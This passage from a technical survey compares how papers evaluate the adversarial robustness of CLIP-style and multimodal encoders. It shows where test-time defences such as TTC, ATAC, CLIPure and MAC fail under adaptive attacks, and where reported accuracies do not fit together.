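| FARE | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% |

FARE's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 7.5 points higher than the published encoder's but 8.2 points lower than the retrained one's. Its advantage in held-out clean accuracy shrinks from 10.2 points to 7.4 when it is compared with the retrained encoder, which is still substantial. When a new method beats an old checkpoint by ten points on ImageNet, the whole gain may come from better training settings.

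The tuning dataset changes baselines' robust accuracy just as much. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments at 1/255, training on ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet raised FARE's held-out robust accuracy by 14 points and brought it level with TeCoA, though the sets of test datasets differed slightly. Yu and colleagues trained their FARE baseline on Tiny-ImageNet with two PGD steps. Much of TGA-ZSR's 23.8-point lead may therefore come from a setting that doesn't suit FARE.

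TGA-ZSR also did poorly outside its own paper's setup. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, where all the methods were trained on ImageNet at 4/255, it had the lowest held-out robust accuracy, less than half of FARE's. A plausible reason is that its loss weights suit Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, since Yu and colleagues had to change one of them just for a different attack. But the encoder and budget changed along with the dataset, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

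Some papers don't retrain a baseline. The TeCoA results in the paper by Fu and colleagues match those of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, down to the mistaken clean PCAM entry, so Fu and colleagues probably copied them. Copying saves a lot of computation, but the comparison is fair only if the new method is tested with the same attack under the same conditions.

### The same weights in different papers

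Model size has a large effect on accuracy even when the training method and test datasets stay the same. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-L/14 with FARE at 4/255 and tested both on the same 13 held-out datasets. The smaller encoder scored 48.6% on clean images and 21.9% under attack at 4/255, while the larger one scored 61.1% and 32.4%. The 10.5-point gain under attack is larger than most of the gains reported for new methods.

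To see how much the evaluation alone matters, one needs two papers that test the same weights. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* includes the public ViT-L/14 weights of TeCoA and FARE, apparently the versions trained at 4/255. Ten of its held-out datasets also appear in the evaluation by Schlarmann and colleagues, which allows a direct comparison:

| Encoder and measure | Schlarmann and colleagues | *Quality Text, Robust Vision* |
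|---|---|---|
| TeCoA-4, clean | 49.8% | 47.2% |
| FARE-4, clean | 57.3% | 54.7% |
| TeCoA-4, at 4/255 | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| FARE-4, at 4/255 | 28.6% | 28.1% |

The robust averages agree within half a point, although one paper used two forms of APGD and the other used AutoAttack, each on its own sample of 1,000 images per dataset. For these encoders, AutoAttack's other two attacks seem to add little. Image size made no clear difference either. Schlarmann and colleagues kept CIFAR-10 images at their original size and the other paper enlarged them to 224 × 224, but the CIFAR-10 results under attack differ by no more than sampling error.

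Clean accuracy agrees less well between the two papers. FARE-4 scores 70.4% on ImageNet in one and 64.4% in the other, and 43.8% and 33.7% on DTD, a dataset of textures. Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. Different prompts are the most likely cause. Schlarmann and colleagues average the text embeddings of several templates per class, whereas *Quality Text, Robust Vision* gives the single template "a photo of {class}". But averaging templates gained Radford and colleagues only 3.5 points on ImageNet, so prompts may not explain the whole difference. Oddly, FARE-4's ImageNet accuracy under attack is almost identical in the two papers (33.3% and 33.2%).

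A published average also depends on which datasets it covers. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports 22.4% for FARE on the mid-sized ViT-B/16 and 25.5% on ViT-L/14, but the first average covers 16 datasets and the second only 12. On the 12 shared datasets, ViT-B/16 scores 19.5%, so the difference is 6.0 points instead of 3.1.

### Certified accuracy and the $\ell_2$ norm

*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2024) reports certified accuracy, a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. It uses randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common prediction.

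Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the correct label. If an attacker moves the image by an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), that probability can fall at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this value stays above one half, which means

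$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A certificate for a radius of 0.5 requires $p$ above 97.7% when $\sigma=0.25$, but only above 84.1% when $\sigma=0.5$. However, the copies are noisier at the larger $\sigma$ and so harder to classify. Testers estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

CLIP classifies noisy images poorly, so Choi and colleagues first denoise each copy with part of a text-to-image diffusion model. They adapt the diffusion model and the classifier to images generated from the class names, so they need no real training images. The table gives averages over eight datasets for ViT-B/32.

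| Encoder | Attacked, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Certified, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Attacked, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | Certified, $\ell_2$ 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.0% | – | 1.5% | – |
| TeCoA | 36.8% | – | 16.1% | – |
| Choi and colleagues | 53.7% | 44.5% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

At both budgets, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is higher than TeCoA's accuracy under attack. Apart from statistical error, a better attack couldn't reverse this ranking, because it could only lower TeCoA's accuracy and couldn't push the smoothed classifier's below the certified figure. The smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack is a less reliable measure. On EuroSAT at a budget of 1.0, it is 28.2% and the certified accuracy is 5.0%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two.

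None of this ranks the smoothed classifier against an encoder tested at $\ell_\infty$ 1/255, because the two norms allow different attacks. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each of them by 1/255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255}\approx 1.52,$$

which is three times the 0.5 budget. A certificate at 0.5 covers $\ell_\infty$ attacks only up to about 0.33/255. In the other direction, an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.5 may change 25 values by 0.1 each, or about 25 steps out of 255, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids that. Neither budget contains the other, so 44.5% certified could go with more or less robustness at 1/255 than an encoder that scores 32% there. A certificate that covered all of 1/255 would need a radius of 1.52. On ImageNet, Choi and colleagues certified 13.0% at a radius of 1.25 without the adaptation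 step, using $\sigma=0.5$, and the share at 1.52 can only be the same or lower.

### Which protocols match?

| Source | Encoder | Tuning data | Test budget | Attack | Datasets in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) | L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255, 4/255 | APGD, two losses | 13 held-out |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) | B/16, L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 16 or 12 held-out |
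| Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) | H/14 | DataComp-1B, from scratch | 4/255 | APGD, two losses | ImageNet and 14 others |
| Cui and colleagues (2026) | B/32 | ImageNet | 2/255 | APGD, two losses | ImageNet and 15 held-out |
| Xing and colleagues (2026) | B/32 | Web pairs; ImageNet for baselines | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 14 held-out |
| Yu and colleagues (2024) | B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | PGD (100 steps), AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet and 15 held-out |
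| Fu and colleagues (2026) | B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | PGD (10 steps), APGD with two losses | Tiny-ImageNet and 15 held-out |
| Choi and colleagues (2024) | B/32 | Generated images | $\ell_2$ 0.5, 1.0 | Certificate and attack | 8 |

The first three rows can be compared at 4/255 within each dataset. On ImageNet, the three papers report robust accuracies of 33.3%, 33.2% and 35.4% for FARE-4, and 44.3%, 42.0% and 42.5% for TeCoA-4. Differences of this size are normal for samples of 1,000 images. One can therefore compare Delta-CLIP with QT-AFT, the caption-based method from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, although neither paper does so. At 4/255, Delta-CLIP scores 60.0% on ImageNet and 88.0% on Stanford Cars, while QT-AFT on ViT-L/14 scores 32.3% and 11.8%. These gaps are far too large to come from differences in evaluation, but Delta-CLIP's larger encoder and longer training may account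 for much of them.

The two Tiny-ImageNet papers' results under AutoAttack aren't comparable, as the PMG-AFT figures show, although the papers look like the closest match in the table. Their clean results also need a correction. The undefended CLIP averages 64.4% for Yu and colleagues and 59.9% for Fu and colleagues, and nearly all of the difference comes from Caltech-101, where it scores 85.3% and 19.4% respectively. The 19.4% is almost certainly an evaluation error, such as mismatched class names. Without Caltech-101, the averages are 63.0% and 62.6%.

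Xing and colleagues' results at 1/255 don't match the ViT-B/32 results of Schlarmann and colleagues either. Both groups trained FARE on ImageNet and measured similar clean accuracy (59.5% and 60.5%), but Xing and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 21.0% for it, while Schlarmann and colleagues report 38.0%. The lists of datasets differ, but hardly enough to explain a 17-point gap. AdvFLYP's 34.9% is higher than the FARE baseline in its own paper, and the fact that it is lower than Schlarmann and colleagues' 38.0% doesn't show that AdvFLYP is less robust than their FARE encoder.

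## Can defences that act at test time be judged by the same numbers?

A test-time defence leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and instead alters the image, its embedding or the text prompt at inference. Clean and robust accuracy have the same meaning for these defences as for fine-tuned encoders, but robust accuracy is much harder to measure. PGD on a fine-tuned encoder attacks the classifier's whole image side, whereas with a test-time defence it misses the steps the defence adds. Reported robust accuracies of about 80% and 90% have fallen below 10% when researchers attacked those steps as well.

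Let $R_D(\epsilon)$ be the robust accuracy of the whole defended system. Most papers on these defences search for the image that maximises the loss of the bare encoder, then test the defended system on that image. The image lies within the budget, so the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on $R_D(\epsilon)$. The bound can be very loose, because the search does not take the defence into account. An adaptive attack does so by maximising the loss of the whole system.

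### How the defences work

TTC, short for test-time counterattack, perturbs the image a second time. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, observed that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. They call this "false stability" and use it to detect attacks:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far the embedding moves, relative to its length.
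2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still on.
3. Otherwise, take a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, within a budget of 4/255. This needs no label.
4. Average the perturbations from all steps, with most of the weight on the last, add the result to the image and classify it.

CLIPure works on the embedding instead. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, start from the idea that attacked images have unlikely embeddings, which a defence can make more likely:

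1. Embed the image and scale the vector to length 1.
2. Estimate how likely the embedding is. CLIPure-Cos uses its cosine similarity to the text "a photo of a.", with no class name. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model of CLIP embeddings taken from the image generator DALL·E 2.
3. Move the embedding in the direction that raises this estimate, and repeat for ten steps.
4. Classify the result as usual.

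ATAC compares the image with altered copies of itself. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, rely on the fact that flips and rotations weaken an attack but hardly change what a picture shows:

1. Make five views of the image: a mirror image and rotations by ±15° and ±30°.
2. Embed the image as $f_x$ and the views as $f_{x_i}$, and compute the differences $d_i=f_x-f_{x_i}$ and their mean $\bar d$.
3. Average the cosine similarities between each $d_i$ and $\bar d$. A high value means that all the views moved the embedding in the same direction, which Su and Balogh take as a sign of an attack.
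4. If the average exceeds 0.85, replace the embedding with $f_x+7\bar d$. Otherwise leave it alone.

The sign in the last step looks wrong. If the views lie closer to the clean embedding, then $\bar d$ as printed points away from them, and adding it would move the embedding further in the direction of the attack. This is probably a slip in the paper, since the reported accuracies are hard to explain unless the correction moves the embedding towards the views.

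MAC, introduced in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026), is a successor to TTC. It counterattacks both the image and a randomly altered copy, then averages the two predictions. It scales each counterattack by how much a further random alteration moves the embedding, whereas TTC uses a yes-or-no test.

| Defence | Test data | Budget | Clean accuracy (undefended CLIP) | Reported robust accuracy | Time relative to CLIP |
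|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, 2 steps | 16 datasets | 1/255 | 59.8% (61.5%) | 39.2% | – |
| TTC, 5 steps | 16 datasets | 4/255 | 56.0% (61.5%) | 20.6% | 5.7× |
| CLIPure-Cos | ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.3% (74.9%) | 72.6% | 1.1× |
| CLIPure-Diff | ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% (74.9%) | 65.0% | 28× |
| ATAC | 13 datasets | 4/255 | 60.2% (62.6%) | 80.9% | 5.1× |
| MAC | 10 datasets | 4/255 | 58.7% (58.9%) | 45.2% | 2.3× |

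The times come from each defence's own paper, except TTC's, which Su and Balogh measured. None of the robust accuracies in the table comes from a working attack on the whole defended system.

### Why high clean accuracy comes easily

Adversarial fine-tuning changes how the encoder processes every image. TTC and ATAC first test whether an image looks attacked and mostly leave it unchanged if it doesn't. Their clean accuracy therefore depends largely on how often that test wrongly flags a clean image. A defence that never flagged any image would have slightly higher clean accuracy than ATAC but would provide no protection.

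The choice of threshold trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. When Xing, Zhao and Sebe raised TTC's threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 39.2% to 44.5% and clean accuracy fell from 59.8% to 47.8%. With a threshold of 0.7 or less, ATAC applies its correction to so many clean images that its clean accuracy becomes extremely low.

Averaging across datasets can also hide a loss in clean accuracy. Two-step TTC lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 49.4% but raises it on EuroSAT from 42.6% to 53.2%, which slightly more than offsets the ImageNet loss in the average. The EuroSAT gain does not come from the counterattack, since random noise alone gives the same 53.2%.

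The five-step version, which Xing, Zhao and Sebe use against attacks at 4/255, scores only 34.0% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 64.7% on Oxford Pets, where CLIP scores 87.4%. Users have to choose the number of steps before knowing whether there will be an attack or how strong it will be, so they can't combine the two-step version's clean accuracy with the five-step version's robustness. Xing, Zhao and Sebe recommend at most three steps when the attack is unknown. MAC uses one setting throughout, which makes its numbers easier to interpret.

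### ATAC and the leaked label

ATAC's reported robust accuracy is 20.7 points higher than its clean accuracy of 60.2%, but true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The most striking case is Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. ATAC gets 16.5% of the unaltered photographs right and 65.6% of the attacked ones.

Su and Balogh attribute this to how PGD works. It uses the correct label to push the embedding away from the correct class, so the direction of the push contains information about the label. ATAC estimates this direction and reverses it.

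A simplified calculation shows how this can beat clean accuracy. Let $c$ be the clean embedding and $a$ the shift caused by the attack, and suppose that the views keep half of that shift. The attacked embedding is $c+a$ and the views average $c+a/2$. A correction of seven times the difference, towards the views, gives

$$c+a-7\cdot\frac a2=c-2.5a.$$

The resulting embedding is well past the clean one, on the side of the correct class. An image that CLIP misclassifies can now be classified correctly, because the attacker used the correct label to craft the attack, which therefore contains information about that label.

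Su and Balogh tested this idea on six datasets by changing how much the attack relies on the label. ATAC's robust accuracy was 81.4% against standard PGD, but fell to 54.1% when they stopped PGD as soon as CLIP made a mistake. It was 37.5% against an attack that ignores the label and 35.4% against one that aims at a chosen wrong class. Robust accuracy no longer exceeded clean accuracy in any of these three modified tests.

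Su and Balogh also raised the budget to 127.5/255, and ATAC's accuracy rose to 88.7%, with 98.3% on CIFAR-10. At that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. The 98.3% therefore overstates robustness by at least 88 points, although they ran the test to examine their hypothesis and don't present it as a realistic threat.

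A stronger standard attack does not solve the problem. Averaged over the same six datasets, ATAC scores 59.3% under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 60.2% at 4/255. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise when the attack is allowed larger perturbations, so the 60.2% again cannot be a worst case. The evaluation lacks an attack adapted to ATAC.

### CLIPure and the missing gradient

Zhang, Bi and colleagues intended to attack the whole system. Each step of their purification follows a gradient, so an attack through it has to differentiate that gradient, which requires second derivatives. Their code never computed these because they left a software option at its default. The attack ran without an error message, but its gradients were incomplete, so it missed adversarial images that existed. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

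The current version of the paper explains the mistake, though its abstract still contains the old results. CLIPure-Cos had scored 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it scored 3.3% when Zhang, Bi and colleagues retested it with Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients.

The algebra of CLIPure-Cos makes this unsurprising. Let $z$ be the image embedding and $t$ the embedding of "a photo of a.". The gradient of $\cos(z,t)$ with respect to $z$ is a combination of $z$ and $t$, so after any number of steps the purified embedding has the form $az+bt$. If $s_k$ is the text embedding of class $k$, scaled to length 1, the class's score is proportional to

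$$a\,(z\cdot s_k)+b\,(t\cdot s_k).$$

The blank text lies near the centre of the class texts, so $t\cdot s_k$ should be similar for every class and the second term should have little effect on their order. As long as $a$ is positive, the prediction will usually be CLIP's own. This explains the excellent clean accuracy, but it also leaves the defence little room to change predictions. Zhang, Bi and colleagues attribute the clean accuracy to their large step size, which makes the embedding swing back and forth and end near its original direction after ten steps.

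CLIPure-Diff shows why a single check is not enough. Under Square Attack at 8/255, it still averaged 59.9% over 13 datasets, which looked like robustness. Zhang, Bi and colleagues then tried BPDA, which replaces a troublesome step with a simple approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. Yet the same appendix contains a table with 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff under a BPDA attack and a summary that describes it as robust. The lower figure deserves more trust, because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

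An earlier result was suspicious: CLIPure-Diff's accuracy on Stanford Cars was higher at 4/255 than at 2/255. Zhang, Bi and colleagues first attributed this to the randomness of the diffusion model, but now attribute it to the missing gradients.

### What adaptive attacks leave

Before anyone applied test-time defences to CLIP, researchers knew that adaptive attacks can get round such defences in ordinary image classifiers. Croce and others studied those earlier defences in 2022, and Xing, Zhao and Sebe acknowledge the risk. Their main tests assume an attacker who knows CLIP's weights but not that TTC is in use. They give a formula for an adaptive attack on TTC but no results for it.

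Su and Balogh supplied some, along with adaptive attacks on ATAC. They tried two attacks on each defence, and the table shows the more successful one. Kim and Um used BPDA to attack MAC with gradients that pass through all of its steps.

| Defence | Test data | Budget | Original attack | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 6 datasets | 4/255 | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | the same 6 | 4/255 | 79.7% | 7.7% |
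| MAC | 10 datasets | 4/255 | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| CLIPure-Cos | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.1% | 3.3% |

(The TTC and ATAC rows average the published results for single datasets. The paper's own averages under adaptive attack are slightly different, 1.3% and 7.2%.)

All the figures in the last column are upper bounds too, and some may be well above the true value. The adaptive attacks on ATAC took only ten steps. The accuracies under these attacks are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests about 240 images per dataset, but sampling error with that many images is far too small to explain the drops in accuracy. TTC's result comes from a competing paper, and Su and Balogh limited its counterattack to 2/255 in this test, half the usual budget, so TTC might do somewhat better with the full budget.

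The adaptive results also change the comparison with fine-tuning. On the same six datasets at 4/255, a PMG-AFT encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet scores 7.6% under ordinary PGD. ATAC is ten times as robust under the original attack, but the two are level when the attacks target the whole classifier in both cases. ATAC still keeps far more clean accuracy, 57.3% compared with 34.1%. But this PMG-AFT encoder is a weak baseline. The small FARE encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet scored 21.9% at 4/255 on their held-out datasets, with 48.6% clean accuracy.

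MAC's 17.5% is the best of the adaptive results. In the same paper, Kim and Um also report results for other defences under the attack designed for MAC, and R-TPT, which tunes the text prompt for every image, scores 36.2%. This does not show that R-TPT is more robust than MAC, because R-TPT has not yet been tested against an attack designed to defeat it. For the same reason, TTC's 2.4% under the MAC attack does not measure TTC's robustness to an adaptive attack.

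### Is TTC weak even without an adaptive attack?

Kim and Um attacked TTC with 100 PGD steps at 4/255, computed on undefended CLIP, and found that TTC kept only 6.8% accuracy on average across ten datasets. Xing, Zhao and Sebe had used ten steps. On the nine datasets in both papers, TTC's average accuracy falls from 16.7% in the earlier paper to 6.8% in the later one.

The longer attack may not be the only reason. Kim and Um ran TTC with its default settings and measured clean accuracy of 51.8% on ImageNet and 81.9% on Oxford Pets. These figures are close to those of the two-step version (49.4% and 83.4%) and far from those of the five-step version (34.0% and 64.7%). Kim and Um therefore seem to have tested the two-step version, which is meant for weak attacks, whereas the 16.7% comes from the five-step version, which is meant for strong ones. Testing five-step TTC against 100 PGD steps would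 separate the effect of the longer attack from that of the TTC version.

MAC's robust accuracy also depends on the attack being computed against the bare encoder. MAC's random alterations include a slight rotation, shift and change of scale, and when Kim and Um removed these, robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 6.0%. Removing the blur, noise or colour changes lowered it by at most 2.9 points. An attack computed for an image's exact pixels appears to become much less effective when the image moves slightly. An attacker who expects the movement can compute a perturbation that still works after it.

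Xing, Zhao and Sebe also combined TTC with fine-tuning by adding it to a FARE encoder. Average robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 20.0% to 33.9%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 20.0% was measured under an attack on the full deployed system, but the attacker didn't know about TTC when the 33.9% was measured, so the 13.9-point gain could largely vanish under an adaptive attack.

### What to report beside the accuracies

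Test-time defences can be judged by clean and robust accuracy if the paper also reports what the attacker knows, what role randomness plays and how long each input takes.

A paper should say which system the attack was computed on and how the attack got gradients through any non-differentiable steps. Results for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence are also useful, because some real attackers won't, but they belong in a separate column. A gradient-free attack on the whole system is useful alongside a gradient-based one but, as CLIPure-Diff showed, is a poor substitute for it. An input should count as robust only if it survives every attack tried, including adversarial images computed on the encoder without the defence. The defence's settings should be the same at every attack budget and on clean images.

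TTC adds random noise and MAC draws random alterations, so the same image can get different predictions on different runs. An attack on such a system should average its gradients over many draws, and the paper should report how many. It should also say whether an attack counts as successful after one wrong prediction or only if most predictions are wrong. If the system classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, independently on each run, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong prediction. The usual standard deviation between runs does not measure this risk. TTC's average robust accuracy varied by only 0.02 points over three runs, but an average over tens of thousands of images can be that stable even when predictions for individual images change.

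Published estimates of how much TTC slows CLIP depend heavily on the set-up. Su and Balogh measured 3.6 seconds per 1,000 images for CLIP and 20.7 for TTC, or 5.7 times as long. Kim and Um measured 0.06 seconds per image for CLIP and 0.08 for TTC, or 1.3 times as long. Their undefended CLIP took about 17 times as long per image as Su and Balogh's, so fixed work such as loading images probably made up most of their total and made the ratio smaller. Su and Balogh also ran TTC with five steps, which takes longer than two.

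Counting passes through the encoder avoids this problem. CLIP needs one forward pass per image and ATAC needs six, which is close to ATAC's measured ratio of 5.1. MAC takes four gradient steps on each of two views, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. MAC therefore needs at least 16 passes, although its measured ratio is only 2.3.

A fine-tuned encoder such as FARE still needs only one pass, so its robustness adds no computation at inference. ATAC would need six passes through a ViT-L/14, which take more computation than one pass through Delta-CLIP. Delta-CLIP's robust accuracy was also measured under attacks on the whole classifier, so it is the better-supported choice for a user who has that much computation available.

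## How robust are encoders that put image, audio, video and other data in one space?

ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind take sound, video, thermal images and other data as well as ordinary images. Liao and colleagues found that small attacks destroy most of these encoders' accuracy too. They also proposed a repair, which produced the thermal-image accuracies above 90%. Those figures cannot be worst-case accuracies, probably because the attacks were not designed to account for the repair.

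### How the three models align their data

ImageBind has a separate encoder for each kind of data and uses images as the common reference. According to *ImageBind* (2023), training pairs each image with matching data, such as a caption, a sound, a thermal image or motion-sensor readings. The InfoNCE loss has the same form as the image-to-caption half of Delta-CLIP's loss, with the matching data in place of the caption.

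Training never pairs sounds with texts, but both end up near the images they match, and therefore near each other. This makes it possible to classify a sound by comparing it with class names. However, the indirect link is looser than a direct one. If a sound and a text each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same image, their cosine with each other can be as low as 0.62, because the two angles of about 26 degrees can add up.

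LanguageBind uses text as the reference. Its developers froze a language encoder that had already learned to match text with video, then trained encoders for the other kinds of data to match its output. *LanguageBind* (2023) also introduced a dataset of 10 million items for this training, which pairs video, infrared, depth and audio data with text. UniBind aligns all kinds of data to class centres built with the help of large language models. The aim, according to *UniBind* (2024), is a reference that doesn't favour any one kind of data.

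These differences affect clean accuracy, but an attacker can run PGD on all three models just as on CLIP, with the class vectors fixed.

### What does 2/255 mean for a sound or a point cloud?

For a photograph, a budget of 2/255 limits the change to each pixel value. *From Latent to Engine Manifolds* (2024), a study of ImageBind's embedding space, explains that ImageBind treats thermal and depth data as images with a single channel. In a thermal image, the budget still limits the change in each pixel's brightness, which represents heat. At 224 × 224 pixels, the attacker controls 50,176 values instead of the 150,528 in a colour image.

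Sound is more complicated because ImageBind first converts it into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency has at each moment, so an attacker could change either the spectrogram or the original waveform. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about videos with sound by adding a bounded perturbation to the audio itself. On a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 2/255 is 257 steps of 16-bit audio, or about 42 decibels below the loudest possible signal, which a listener could probably hear as a hiss in a quiet recording. On a spectrogram, 2/255 limits the change in energy, usually on a logarithmic scale. The altered spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound, because neighbouring columns describe overlapping stretches of the recording.

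A point cloud is a list of points on an object's surface, each with three coordinates. If the object is scaled to fit between −1 and 1, a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker move every point by up to about 0.4% of the object's width along each axis. Standard image attacks also clip every value to between 0 and 1. Unless the tester rescales the coordinates to that range, clipping alone can move points much farther than the budget allows.

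Equal budgets don't make attacks on different kinds of data equally strong. Researchers can use a budget of 2/255 to compare two models fairly on the same sounds if both tests perturb the same representation, but they can't use it to tell whether sounds are easier to attack than photographs.

### The six-modality benchmark

Liao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 to 2,000 inputs from each of eight datasets. On LLVIP, the two-class thermal dataset, they used only Square Attack and APGD with cross-entropy. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean inputs, then under attack at 2/255 and at 8/255. A dash means they didn't test the combination.

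| Dataset | UniBind | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 82.9, 4.0, 0.3 | 73.1, 3.0, 0.1 | 75.4, 7.0, 0.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 38.6, 0.6, 0.0 | 39.2, 1.2, 0.0 | 42.2, 1.4, 0.0 |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 34.7, 17.0, 13.7 | – | 43.6, 0.6, 0.0 |
| UCF-101 (video of human actions) | 74.3, 20.3, 12.5 | – | 71.5, 0.4, 0.0 |
| N-ImageNet (event camera) | 12.7, 6.2, 2.7 | – | – |
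| ModelNet40 (point clouds) | 71.8, 0.0, 0.0 | – | – |
| LLVIP (thermal) | 72.9, 8.9, 0.2 | 80.0, 17.5, 15.4 | 80.3, 21.3, 16.2 |
| ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 70.6, 7.7, 1.5 | 57.1, 6.9, 1.2 | 94.7, 10.9, 0.7 |

(An event camera records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The paper lists video as unsupported by ImageBind, but ImageBind's image encoder also accepts video, so that gap belongs to the benchmark and not to the model.)

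Accuracy never rises with the attack budget in this table, so the undefended results pass the two logical checks. They also show that clean accuracy reveals little about robustness. LanguageBind's clean accuracy on ESC-50 is 37.6 points higher than ImageBind's, perhaps partly because it was trained to match sounds with text directly, but its lead falls to 4.0 points at a budget of 2/255.

Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs such as audio and point clouds are especially fragile. UniBind's 0.0% on point clouds fits this conclusion, though the kind of range mismatch described above could produce the same result. The audio results don't fit, because at 2/255 all three models keep 11% to 12% of their clean accuracy on ESC-50 but only 4% to 9% on ImageNet.

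Some of the remaining accuracy probably reflects weak attacks. UniBind still classifies 12.5% of UCF-101 videos correctly at 8/255, while LanguageBind is already down to 0.4% at 2/255. UniBind is undefended, so the attack may have worked less well on it, although Liao and colleagues describe it as relatively robust on video. The attack on ImageBind's thermal classification may also have been weak, since quadrupling the attack budget lowers accuracy only from 17.5% to 15.4%. This plateau can't be explained by the model giving every image the same answer, because that would get one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, for an average recall of 50%, and the paper reports 15.8%.

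### A small head over a frozen encoder

To repair UniBind, Liao and colleagues leave its encoder $\phi$ unchanged and place a small neural network, called a head, between the encoder and the class centres. There is one head per kind of data, and they train it in two stages:

1. Train a head $h_1$ on clean inputs to reproduce the encoder's output, by minimising $\|h_1(\phi(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2$.
2. Start a second head $h_2$ from $h_1$ and train it only on attacked inputs. They generated these inputs offline, with APGD at 8/255.

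They compare three losses for the second stage. The L2 loss pulls the attacked input's output towards $h_1(\phi(x))$, the output for the clean version. Cross-entropy pulls it towards the correct class centre. InfoNCE pulls it towards the clean version's output and away from the outputs for other inputs. Most heads took less than three hours to train on one graphics card, and the video head took about 16 hours.

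Some versions also use LoRA, which freezes each layer's weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $\alpha AB$, so the layer's weights become $W_0+\alpha AB$. $A$ and $B$ are narrow, so they have few weights. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a correction of rank 8 has 16,384 weights, 1.6% of the full matrix.

The second stage uses no clean inputs. To justify this for the L2 loss, Liao and colleagues use the triangle inequality. Let $a$ be the second head's output for the attacked input, $b$ the first head's output for the clean input, and $c$ the encoder's clean embedding. Then

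$$\|a-c\|_2\le\|a-b\|_2+\|b-c\|_2.$$

Training makes both terms on the right of the inequality small, so the attacked input ends up near the clean embedding. But clean accuracy depends on $h_2(\phi(x))$, the head's output for an unaltered input, which doesn't appear in the inequality. The head could therefore map every attacked input to the right place and still misplace clean ones. FARE avoids this problem because its loss also covers the unaltered image. Training on a fixed set of attacked inputs doesn't guarantee that clean inputs are covered, and with the L2 loss UniBind's clean accuracy on ESC-50 fell from 70.6% to 19.5%.

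### Accuracy that rises with the budget

Liao and colleagues judge cross-entropy the best of the three losses. The table shows their results for it without LoRA.

| Dataset | Clean, no head | Clean, with head | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.9% | 63.8% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Places365 | 38.6% | 34.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| MSR-VTT | 34.7% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 61.3% | 61.5% |
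| UCF-101 | 74.3% | 51.1% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| N-ImageNet | 12.7% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| ModelNet40 | 71.8% | 31.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| LLVIP | 72.9% | 74.5% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| ESC-50 | 70.6% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 48.3% |

The ModelNet40 results fail both checks, as the LLVIP results do. On ESC-50, accuracy falls below clean accuracy, then rises by 12.9 points between 2/255 and 8/255. That rise would be nearly six standard errors even if the tests had used separate samples of 1,000. The small fluctuations on MSR-VTT and UCF-101 are within sampling error.

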